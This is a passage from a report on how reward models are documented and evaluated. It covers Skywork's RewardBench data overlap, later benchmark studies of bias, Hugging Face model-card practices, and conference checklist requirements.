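The overlap probably didn't put Skywork in first place, since the retrained 27B model still scored higher than the best rival in Skywork's comparison, which had 92.7. This kind of overlap might also do little harm. The script compared questions, but a reward model has to choose between answers. Skywork's training pairs contained Llama's answers to the shared questions, with labels from ArmoRM, so memorizing a question would not necessarily help a model pick the better of RewardBench's two answers.

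The experiment is weaker evidence that cleaning the data improved the models. Skywork reported scores for only one retrained version of each, and the gains were 0.5 and 0.6 points. It also used a small validation set to decide when to stop retraining, which may have affected the results. Results on newer tests are mixed. In a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, the 8B model's average over seven tests fell from 70.1 to 69.1 after the correction, while the 27B model's rose from 70.5 to 71.2.

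The experiment also doesn't rule out reworded test questions, which the script can't find. And Skywork could have chosen data that suited RewardBench without copying any of its questions.

### What if Skywork had released only the weights?

Without the training data, nobody outside Skywork could have counted the matching pairs or retrained the models without them. Evaluators usually check for memorised questions by giving a model the beginning of a question and asking for the rest, but this doesn't work on a reward model that produces only a number. An outsider could have reworded RewardBench's questions and checked whether the scores fell, but could not have told from a fall where the problem came from.

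A list of sources on the model card would have helped a good deal. Magpie Ultra was public, so anyone who knew Skywork had used it could have searched it, though they wouldn't have known which of its 50,000 pairs Skywork had kept.

In this case, outsiders learned about the overlap from the data before a report was available. But publishing data only makes such a search possible; it doesn't ensure that anyone will do one. Nectar, the data used to train Starling, had been public for almost a year when Liu and colleagues ran the same script on it and found 2,394 matching training prompts. The 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX had 15,349 matching prompts.

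Developers who keep their data private avoid this scrutiny. The InternLM2 reward models, which also did well on RewardBench, were trained on 2.4 million unpublished pairs that outsiders cannot search. After Lambert's discovery, RewardBench added a warning flag to models known to have trained on the overlapping data, but it can only flag models whose developers have disclosed what they used.

### Skywork's second generation

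In July 2025 Skywork released eight reward models with a technical report but no training data. The best one beat every earlier open reward model on seven tests. Skywork had started with 40 million public preference pairs, selected 26 million, and then added pairs from the rejected pool with the preferences reversed.

The results made Zhilin Wang, a researcher at Nvidia, suspicious. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) pointed out that the new model had large leads on all the tests even though the tests were poorly correlated with one another. Skywork had not shown that the models were useful for training other models, and it had no plans to release the data. Wang had a stake in this, since Skywork's reward models had just beaten Nvidia's, but he also proposed a test that anyone could repeat.

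Wang used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can recognise correct answers. Each question ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He removed this instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still gave an answer elsewhere, so the change should not have affected which response was correct.

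| Skywork reward model | Original score | After the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, Llama 8B, with the reversed pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Second generation, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Second generation, Qwen 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First generation, Llama 8B, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First generation, Llama 8B, corrected data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

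The best model's score fell more than twice as much as any other's. Wang concluded that it had overfitted to JudgeBench's format, perhaps because the extra training data contained something similar, though he said this was not definitive.

With 154 questions, a drop of 13.6 points means 21 fewer correct verdicts, compared with seven fewer for the version without the reversed pairs. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is small. All five models did worse without the repeated letters, so the letters probably make an answer easier to identify. A model could have learned to rely on them without seeing JudgeBench.

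Wang's other argument from the scores is weaker. He noted that the Llama model did much better than the Qwen model despite training on the same data, scoring 13.4 points higher on one test, RM-Bench. But that Llama model was also trained on the reversed pairs. When both models were trained on the same data, the gap was 10.2 points, and models with different starting points can differ for many reasons.

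Wang's broader complaint was that developers have an incentive to withhold their training data. Most reward-model tests publish their questions and answers, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. If the developer also publishes its training data, others may discover this. Wang compared the situation to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, and honest sellers eventually leave. He suggested that tests should keep some questions private and label each reward model by how much its developer had disclosed.

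### Skywork's additional evidence

Skywork does not seem to have replied to Wang directly. The work later appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. An expanded version of the technical report addresses two of Wang's points.

One problem is contamination. Liu and colleagues say they originally removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt, a looser standard than in 2024, when seven were enough for removal. They later searched the questions and both responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, using a large language model to dismiss matches that were only common phrases, and found no further contamination. This search was much more thorough, but it could still miss a reworded question, and outsiders can't repeat it without the data.

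The expanded report also includes the training results Wang wanted. Liu and colleagues used several reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, then averaged its scores on four chat tests. Llama scored 40.9 with the new 8B reward model but only 31.6 with the corrected 2024 reward model of the same size, compared with 33.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The older reward model had scored 93.1% on RewardBench, so a high score there did not guarantee good results in training.

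These results are good evidence that the new reward models are useful, but they don't settle Wang's suspicion. The training experiments and a separate comparison with human judgements both used the version without the reversed pairs, and that version had shown only a small drop in his test.

### A harder test with new questions

RewardBench's makers had meanwhile built a replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap. For most questions, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones.

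Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Contamination does not explain the whole difference, because the new test's format is harder. Suppose a reward model picks the better of two responses 93% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would rank a good response above three bad ones only 0.93³, or about 80%, of the time, so the format alone would lower its score by about 13 points.

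Malik and colleagues found another sign that developers had tuned their models to the old test. Scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for their own. Skywork's corrected data, however, made little difference on the new questions, where the 27B model scored 75.8 before the correction and 75.3 after it. This also suggests that the original model's strength did not come from the overlap.

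Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well a reward model chooses among answers. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models chose one. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Somebody with only the weights can therefore use the test as a fairly good guide to how well a reward model will choose answers.

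Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped, because they came from a different line of models from the one being trained.

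Even a small mismatch of this kind can hurt training. Different organisations trained Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct to chat, starting from the same base model. A reward model built from Meta's version still did badly at training Tulu. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned only from Skywork's data and the reinforcement learning used Tulu's prompts.

Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe for a good reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the weights. Without a methods paper or training code, nobody can copy the recipe reliably. A model card that names the starting checkpoint would let users spot a mismatch, but researchers had to run experiments to show that the mismatch mattered.

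It may not always matter so much. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training a Qwen model with the new Llama-based reward model raised its average to 52.3, from 40.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different prompts and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anyone choosing a reward model for a new project would still need to try it on a small scale first.

### Style and length

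Some faults remain even when developers publish all their data. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than a subtly wrong one. In its hard version, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's corrected data. The model got 87.6% of the easy comparisons right, 70.6% of the normal ones and 42.4% of the hard ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so style often outweighed content in the model's scores.

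Users would not have learned this from the documentation. Skywork had published its data and explained where they came from. The data included OffsetBias, a dataset designed to stop reward models from favoring responses for features such as length. A reader could reasonably have expected little style bias, and only a test revealed how much there was. The starting model may also matter, because Skywork's own Llama-based model, trained on the same data, got 49.3% of the hard comparisons right.

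*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between response length and score in RewardBench 2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that longer responses always score higher. The correlation was 0.27 for a Skywork reward model built on Llama and 0.30 for one built on Qwen, although the paper describes both as trained to have no length bias. These figures don't prove that the models reward padding, since the longer responses may sometimes be better.

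Efforts to remove a length bias can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses experiments by Fein and colleagues in which leading reward models had become more likely to prefer a short, wrong solution to a mathematics problem over a long, correct one. The paper attributes this to the way developers had balanced the lengths of responses in their preference data.

If a methods paper explains how the developer balanced answer lengths in the training data, users know which fault to look for. They still have to compare the reward model's scores for long correct answers and short wrong ones to find out whether the developer overcorrected.

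### The labeller's preferences

A reward model can also pick up the preferences of the people or models that labelled its data. Liu and colleagues compared different labelling methods against carefully checked human judgements. Language models alone agreed with those judgements on 75% of the questions with fairly objective answers and 63% of the subjective ones. Agreement rose to 93% and 84% when the models also had similar human-labelled examples to guide them.

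Reward models trained on these two sets of labels would therefore learn noticeably different preferences. Documentation is much more useful here than for style, because it can warn users about the labeller's known biases, as Starling's model card did. But saying that "humans and AI" supplied the labels would be too vague, because the result depended heavily on how they worked together. People working without help from language models agreed with the checked judgements on only 81% of the objective questions, a lower rate than the guided language models.

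### Values from the starting model

Two reward models trained on identical preference data can still have different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested each model's entire vocabulary, so they didn't have to guess in advance which answers would score highest.

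Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same data. In the larger study, the Gemma models tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends", and the Llama models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The researchers found the same difference in the Gemma and Llama language models from which the reward models were built.

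To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, with the same data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 corrected preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, they needed about 100,000 pairs to remove most of it, and a Qwen model still differed from the other two after that much training. Some reward models from another team still differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method that deliberately preserves more of the starting model.

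Single words are a crude measure of values. People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on tax advice. The researchers used 54 differently worded prompts and cite similar results for longer answers, but they did not train chat models with these reward models to see how far the preferences carried over.

The model card usually names the starting model, and users can often work it out from the weights if it doesn't. Before these experiments, however, someone who knew that a reward model came from Llama could not have inferred which values it had inherited. The developers probably didn't know either, so even a complete methods paper, published promptly, would not have described those values.

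## What documentation have model hubs asked for, and what have they received?

A developer who isn't ready to publish a paper can still put the main facts about a model on its card on the day of release. Hugging Face offers templates, forms and advice for this but doesn't require a card, and about a third of the models on the hub have no card.

### From a proposal at Google to a file on the hub

Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a tutorial for developers, credits the idea of model cards to a paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google. In 2019 they proposed that every model come with a short document in a standard format. Developers would use it to describe the model's intended uses and limits, and to break down its test results by groups of people and by combinations of groups, such as older women.

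Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where the model card is a README file that the hub displays as the model's page. The *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) introduced a new template, instructions for filling it in and a tool for people who don't program. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology affects society. In a small team, one person probably has to fill all three roles.

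One of the original aims, reporting results for combinations of groups, has largely disappeared. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) picked 48 long cards from among the thousand most popular models and sorted their contents under the 2019 headings. Forty-four of the cards had no such results.

### What the hub requires

The tutorial states that "Model cards are not a requirement when publishing models". Hugging Face's main reference page, *Model Cards*, and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* explain what developers should add and what happens when they do.

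| Item | What Hugging Face does about it |
|---|---|
| Model card | Offers a template; developers can publish without one |
| Licence | Prompts for it, with a menu of common licences |
| Base model | Recommends naming it, and links the new model to the old one |
| Training datasets | Recommends listing them, and links to any that are on the hub |
| Paper | Recommends citing it if there is one |
| Evaluation results | Accepts files that give a score, a date and a source |
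| Gated access | Lets the developer set conditions for downloading |

Developers see the prompts in a form when they write the model card on the website, so someone who uploads the files with a script may never see them.

Outsiders can propose evaluation results for anyone's model, and the hub labels these scores as coming from the community. This is useful when the weights come out before the paper, because testers can put their results on the model's page in the meantime.

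Gated access, by contrast, lets developers make demands of users. Hugging Face recommends it for models with possible harmful uses or commercial restrictions. It also causes a lot of annoyance. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models. Access and licensing came up 137 times, especially with Meta's Llama models, and documentation and sample code came up 72 times.

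A developer who ignores the prompts gets a warning, but the repository can still be public. One public repository has the notice "empty or missing yaml metadata in repo card" at the top of its page. The metadata is a block of labelled fields, such as the licence and base model, that the hub uses for searches and links. Below the warning, the developer promises the complete weights, tokenizer files and loading code, and says some files are still uploading. The card gives no licence, training data or test results.

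### Counting the cards

Model cards have become more common. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models. That is 42.8%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. The researchers chose Hugging Face over GitHub partly because GitHub lets each user decide the form of a README.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) later found model cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models. The share was almost the same in December 2025, when *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reported that 753,881 of 2,305,649 models had no card.

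Nearly all widely used models have a model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026.

But many developers never fill in the card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that the two most common words in 1.58 million cards, excluding very common ones such as "the", were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's template puts "More Information Needed" in each empty slot, so many cards are probably little more than blank templates. Laufer and colleagues report a median length of about 238 words. They also found that cards tend to get shorter and contain more automatically generated text as developers build new models from existing ones.

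The studies' findings on what model cards contain are harder to compare, because developers use different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

| What the researchers looked for | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
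| Description of the training data, in a training section | 32,111 cards, 2022 (Liang and colleagues) | About 24% |
| Limits of the training data, including bias, in a limitations section | The same cards | About 5% |
| Any keyword on harmful bias | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | 37% |
| Any mention of bias or fairness | 100 cards, 2025 (Mamirov and colleagues) | About 60% |
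| A licence | Whole hub, earlier count (White and colleagues) | 35% |
| A licence | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | 85% |

The two figures for Liang and colleagues come from multiplying the share of cards that had the section by the share of those sections that covered the topic. They are probably too low, because the researchers' program found sections by searching for keywords and would miss descriptions of the data under unusual headings.

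The higher figures for bias come from more generous counting. Chae and colleagues required only a single keyword, while Mamirov and colleagues counted superficial mentions as well as detailed ones, in a much smaller sample. The licence figures differ mainly because the first covers the whole hub, including test uploads and abandoned projects, while the second covers models that hundreds of thousands of people may depend on.

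Documentation can also mention a topic while telling readers almost nothing useful about it. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often contain only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe the tests or the failures. They also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way that another model supplied their training data or preferences, which is one of the first things a user of a reward model needs to know.

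Even a clearly stated licence may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that developers who adapt a model tend to choose a more permissive licence than the original one, sometimes contrary to the original licence's terms.

### Does a better card bring more users?

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether good documentation attracts users, which would give developers a reason to write it even if no rule required it. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

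The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they had left alone, to separate the effect of the cards from any rise or fall across the whole hub.

They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

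Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference between the batches, though Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first. Chance is a simpler explanation. If five of the 16 models had happened to double their downloads and the rest had stayed level, the average would have risen by 31%. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%. A good card may therefore bring some extra downloads, but the experiment is too small to show how many or to rule out a true effect close to zero.

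*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, though not an experiment. It compared 31 features of 66,909 models, defining popular models as the top 10% by monthly downloads and unpopular ones as the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the unpopular ones, and had more sample code and more links to papers and GitHub.

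Card lengths in the two groups overlap a good deal. If one card were picked at random from each group, the popular model's card would be longer about 65% of the time. It's also unclear whether the longer card or the popularity came first. A large company can afford both a good model and a writer for the card, and a developer whose model is already popular has a reason to improve the page.

The sample leaves out most of the hub's models. Wu and colleagues started with 2.67 million and removed any that were less than six months old, had small files or had fewer than two likes. Even their "unpopular" models had therefore attracted some attention. The age limit matters more here because it excludes models in the months when their users are most likely to be waiting for a paper.

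Popular models were not noticeably more likely to list a licence, training datasets or test results in their metadata. A developer who imitated them would write a longer card with more code and links, but might still leave out the training datasets.

Documentation and downloads are nearly unrelated among the most popular models. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords on the model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found a correlation of −0.04 between downloads and similarity to a draft standard for 39 top models, compared with 0.33 for 92 less popular ones. A card may help an obscure model get noticed, but people probably choose between well-known models for other reasons.

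### Grading schemes

A public grade might reward developers for good documentation if users don't. The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues, sorts 17 components of a model release into three classes. To reach a class, a developer must release every component in it, nearly all under open licences.

| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, weights, technical report or research paper, test results, model card and data card |
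| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the test data |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus the training data, a detailed research paper, data-preparation code and intermediate checkpoints |

Under the framework, a model released without a report can't enter even the lowest class, but once the report arrives, the model gets the same grade as one that had a report from the start. The framework requires a file that gives the model's release date and lists its components, but the components aren't dated, so a reader can't use the file to calculate how long the documentation was delayed.

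Developers grade themselves with an online tool and can display a badge. White and colleagues rely on other people to dispute false claims.

Mamirov and colleagues propose a scoring scheme in which safety evaluation is worth 25% of the score and training data 15%. Stating the model's release date is worth 0.5%, and so is linking to a paper and other resources. The scheme doesn't score how soon the developer published any of this information, and neither did the disclosure audit by Ul Islam and Zaman.

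Measuring how promptly documentation appears would not take much more work. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search the web for the documentation of 50 models and grade it, for less than $3. Running the same program on the day of release and every month afterwards would show what was missing at first and when it arrived.

### A draft standard and machine-written cards

A standard could settle what belongs on a card. In September 2025, a consortium convened by NIST, the US standards agency, produced an early draft with templates for documenting datasets and models. Such drafts are meant to go on to the International Organization for Standardization.

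Bajcsy and Keyrouz, who have links to NIST but don't speak for it, want to keep the draft up to date by comparing it regularly with the cards that developers write. Their method counts shared words, which is a serious weakness because a card can match the draft's vocabulary without giving any of the information.

The blank templates also distort the comparison. For example, "mixed" and "precision", which refer to a training setting, are among the most common words in the cards. Hugging Face's template includes a list of precision settings that stays in the file if nobody edits it, but Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the words are common because developers like to give specific details. Anyone who revised the standard to match common practice would partly be copying the template. The word counts also seem to have errors, since "available" and "number" are listed as words that never appear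 in the cards.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models. Developers would have to name the earlier models that influenced their model, and explain how they shaped its behaviour and tested its safety. ArmoRM's users would have learned from such a card that GPT-4 produced many of the ratings the model was trained on.

Developers could also have a program write the card. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the files and papers for their 48 models and had it fill in a standard template with 32 sections. A panel of other language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others.

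Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, and about 23% were claims that the program had made up or inferred without evidence. Some problems began with the developers. For example, the configuration file for BLOOM, an open language model, gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens, while the paper gives 250,680.

The program's main weakness is that it needs a paper. Toma and colleagues repeated the exercise without the paper for the 26 models that had one. None of the new cards explained why the developers had chosen their training data, 17 didn't name the training datasets, and 23 had no overall test results. So when the weights come out first, the program has the least to work with when users most need a card. These were also popular models with unusually good documentation, so the results for a typical upload would probably be worse.

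### Where a reward model's minimum record would go

Hugging Face has fields for some of the items in the one-page minimum record for a reward model.

| Item in the minimum record | Place on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Base-model field, which names the model but not the exact version |
| Hash of the released files | No field needed; the hub's file system computes one for large files |
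| Source of the preference data | Dataset field |
| Who or what judged the responses, and under which instructions | Free text only |
| Search for test questions in the data | Free text only |
| Template, maximum length and truncation side | Tokenizer files |
| Token at which to read the score, and whether higher is better | Free text or sample code |
| Intended uses and known biases | Headings in the template, then free text |
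| Published scores | Evaluation files, with a date and a source |
| Number of other versions tested, and their results | Free text only |

A developer can already put the whole record on the card, but users can't search free text as they can search the fields. For example, they can filter the hub for reward models that list a particular dataset, but not for those that learned from GPT-4's judgements. They may be able to find that out indirectly by following the dataset link, if the dataset has a good card of its own.

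When a developer adds a link to a paper, the hub tags the model so that visitors can find other models that cite the same work. The hub has no field for a paper that the developer has promised, or for its due date, so developers put the promise in an ordinary sentence. One such sentence stayed on the Starling cards long after the conference paper came out.

Hugging Face handles new versions of a model better than it handles papers that are still to come. When a developer enters the new model's name on the old model's card, visitors see a banner with a link to the new one. A similar field for an expected paper could show a date, then replace it with a link when the paper appears. It would also give researchers a list of promised papers to follow up on.

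## What have conferences and leaderboards required, and whom do their rules reach?

Hugging Face lets developers publish weights with a blank model card or none at all. Conferences have more leverage because they can reject a paper whose authors leave questions unanswered. They have mostly used that leverage to make authors describe what they have released, and much less often to make them release anything.

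### What authors must state and supply

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the largest general machine learning conferences. ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the main conferences on language technology, including EMNLP. Everything in the table is due when authors submit the paper. "Desk rejection" means the organisers reject a paper without sending it to reviewers.

| Venue | What authors must state | What they must supply | If they don't |
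|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Answers to 16 questions, each with a short reason | Some reasonable way to reproduce the results; code is optional | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing |
| NeurIPS 2026, Evaluations and Datasets track | The data's limits, biases and intended uses, in a standard metadata file | Any new dataset; code, if the contribution is a software tool | Desk rejection for clear failures |
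| ACL Rolling Review | Answers on data, models, experiments and annotators; a section on limitations | Nothing beyond the paper; model cards are encouraged | Desk rejection for misleading or systematically missing answers |
| ICML 2026 | The work's likely impact, for which a stock sentence often suffices | Nothing beyond the paper, but available code counts in its favour | Rejection without review for breaking the rules |
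| ICLR 2027 | How the authors used AI | Nothing beyond the paper; code is encouraged | No penalty for leaving out the recommended statement on reproducibility |

The NeurIPS checklist has several questions about models. If a paper's main contribution is a new model, other researchers must have some way to use or rebuild it. Authors should give the version and licence of any existing model or dataset they used. Question 13 is whether, for anything new that the authors release, "the documentation [is] provided alongside the assets". This comes closest to a rule against releasing weights before documentation, but it applies only when somebody submits a paper, so a team whose weights had been public for eleven months without documentation could truthfully answer yes if it had added the documentation by then.

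The penalties are also mild. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", and the last two are generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS lets "N/A" mean either "not applicable" or "not available", so readers can tell only from the written reason whether the question was irrelevant or the authors had no answer.

The rules for datasets are much stricter. In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS requires that reviewers be able to open a new dataset without asking the authors for it. A program checks the metadata file and the links, and reviewers get its report. A team that submits preference data to this track must therefore give reviewers access to it. If the same team submits a reward model to the main track, it can keep the preference data private as long as reviewers have another way to check the results.

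Both NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review ask for the full instructions given to human annotators. Those instructions would be among the most useful things to know about a reward model, but many reward models, including Starling and Skywork's 2024 models, learn mainly from the judgements of other models. For a paper on such a model, "not applicable" could be a fair answer to the question about human participants. In its last question, NeurIPS covers language models that play an important part in the method, but it asks only whether the paper describes their use.

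### A completed checklist

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. The preprint ends with a completed NeurIPS checklist, and three of the answers are hard to reconcile with the paper.

| Question | Answer and reason | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors credit existing assets and respect their licences? | N/A, because the paper uses none | A reward model built from a Qwen model and trained on the public Math-Shepherd dataset |
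| Did they document new assets? | N/A, because the paper releases none | A link to the code |
| Did they report error bars or similar information? | Yes, because the results support the main claims | A main results table with single scores and no error bars |

This looks more like haste than concealment. Sun and colleagues report the starting model, dataset, batch size, learning rate and hardware in the paper itself. Someone who read only the checklist would learn less and get the wrong idea about where the reward model came from.

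A reviewer who noticed the contradictions could raise them in the review and ask about them when the authors respond. Under the NeurIPS handbook, the reviewer could also flag an ethical concern. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the conference's chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, which is sensible because authors who expected a "no" to count against them would have a reason to write "N/A".

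Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has treated a badly completed checklist as possible grounds for desk rejection. It lists answering "yes" to every question, including irrelevant ones, among the common faults. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers announced that they would publish the answers with accepted papers, partly in the hope that authors would take more care. NeurIPS also publishes its checklists. Readers can therefore catch wrong answers that the reviewers missed, though by then the paper is in the proceedings.

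### Do checklists change what authors do?

The evidence suggests that checklists help somewhat, but none of it comes from an experiment in which some authors had one and others did not.

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist, an earlier version of the current one, and a policy that encouraged authors to submit code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The checklist's contribution to that rise is unknown, because the code policy began at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common. Only about a third of reviewers said they found the checklist answers useful.

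Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-technology conferences. They found signs that authors reported more about their training settings and how much computing they used after the checklist was introduced. Only 46% of submissions claimed to make their code public. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, which may mean that careful researchers write better papers. This link also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when they shouldn't.

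In 2024, NeurIPS tried a different approach, letting authors use a language model to compare their checklist answers with their paper before submitting it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the trial, for which authors volunteered 234 papers. More than 70% of survey respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or answers. But the volunteers were probably more conscientious than most authors, and the survey recorded intended revisions rather than actual ones. Authors reported 52 problems with the assistant, including 20 about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. The researchers also got better marks from it by inventing justifications, so it would do little to stop authors who wanted to mislead.

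These studies measure what authors put in their papers. They don't show whether people who download a model get better or earlier documentation.

### Papers without weights, and weights without papers

Conference rules reach only developers who submit papers. Llama 4, for example, had no paper, so reviewers had nothing to question. The rules work better on the opposite problem, in which researchers publish a paper but don't release the weights.

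The satellite-imagery survey is a good measurement of that problem. It covers 152 papers from 2019 to 2025, 39% of which came with no weights. About half of the papers without weights had public code, so anyone who wanted to use one of those models would have had to train it again. Language models extracted the details. The researchers resolved disagreements between two automated passes, and five people checked a sample of 37 papers.

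*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* proposes that researchers who expect others to reuse a model should release its weights under a named licence by the time they submit the final, "camera-ready" version of the paper, or state what prevents them. The survey also recommends that conferences require anonymous copies of the weights at submission if a paper's central claims depend on them, because reviewers can't check files that authors have only promised.

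The second recommendation matters because, if the camera-ready deadline were the only one, a paper could be public for at least five months before outsiders could run the model. ICLR's deadline for 2027 papers was 16 September 2026, and the organisers plan to send instructions for the final version in mid-February.

Papers at major conferences were more likely to come with weights. The conferences' rules may be part of the reason, but major conferences also attract well-funded teams that can afford to package a model for other people.

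Releasing the weights doesn't remove the need for documentation. The survey found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same test, using nominally the same method. In 47 of them, the scores were at least five points apart. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another, and the papers don't give enough detail to explain the difference.

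### Does anonymous review delay the paper?

These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but their current rules give a developer little basis for claiming that it can't post a methods paper early because reviewers would learn who wrote it.

All four venues let authors post a paper under their own names while it is under review. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for such preprints, and ICLR allows them even if they are almost identical to the submission. ACL Rolling Review restricted preprints around the time of review until 15 February 2024.

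The rules on publicity are less clear. ICML forbids authors to advertise a paper as an ICML submission during review, but they can still post it and give talks about it. NeurIPS warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission may break its rules, but doesn't explain what counts as aggressive. A company that launches a reward model with a blog post, a thread and a chart of scores might worry about linking these to its paper. A cautious team could wait for the verdict. In 2026 that would have taken 118 days from the start of reviewing in the evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main track's timetable. The team would presumably have to hold back its announcement post as well, which developers seldom do.

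ACL Rolling Review is the only one of the four that rewards authors for waiting to post a preprint under their names. Anonymous submissions can win special awards and get priority in borderline decisions. Authors who commit to not posting a named preprint risk desk rejection if they post one before the reviewing editors have written their summaries. These rules give a team that has already released its weights an incentive to leave users without a paper for longer, though nobody seems to have measured how many teams respond to it.

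Anonymity also makes it harder for reviewers to check the released weights. A model on Hugging Face usually sits under its developer's name, and ICML forbids links to repositories that identify the authors. NeurIPS accepts supplementary files of up to 100 megabytes, but a reward model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The team can link to a second, anonymous copy, but reviewers then don't see the public model card or the files people are downloading, so they can't easily check that the paper describes the same model.

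Conferences differ in when they show the public a submitted paper with its authors' names. ICLR reveals the names on every submission after its decisions, including rejected and withdrawn papers. For ICLR 2027, it is due to do this on 9 December 2026, 84 days after the submission deadline. At NeurIPS and ICML, authors choose whether to make a rejected paper public. If a developer promises a paper and submits it only to NeurIPS, users might therefore never see the finished account of its method.

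### What leaderboards ask for

Most leaderboards require very little documentation. They could require more on the day developers release a model, when it would be most useful, because developers want a high rank that day.

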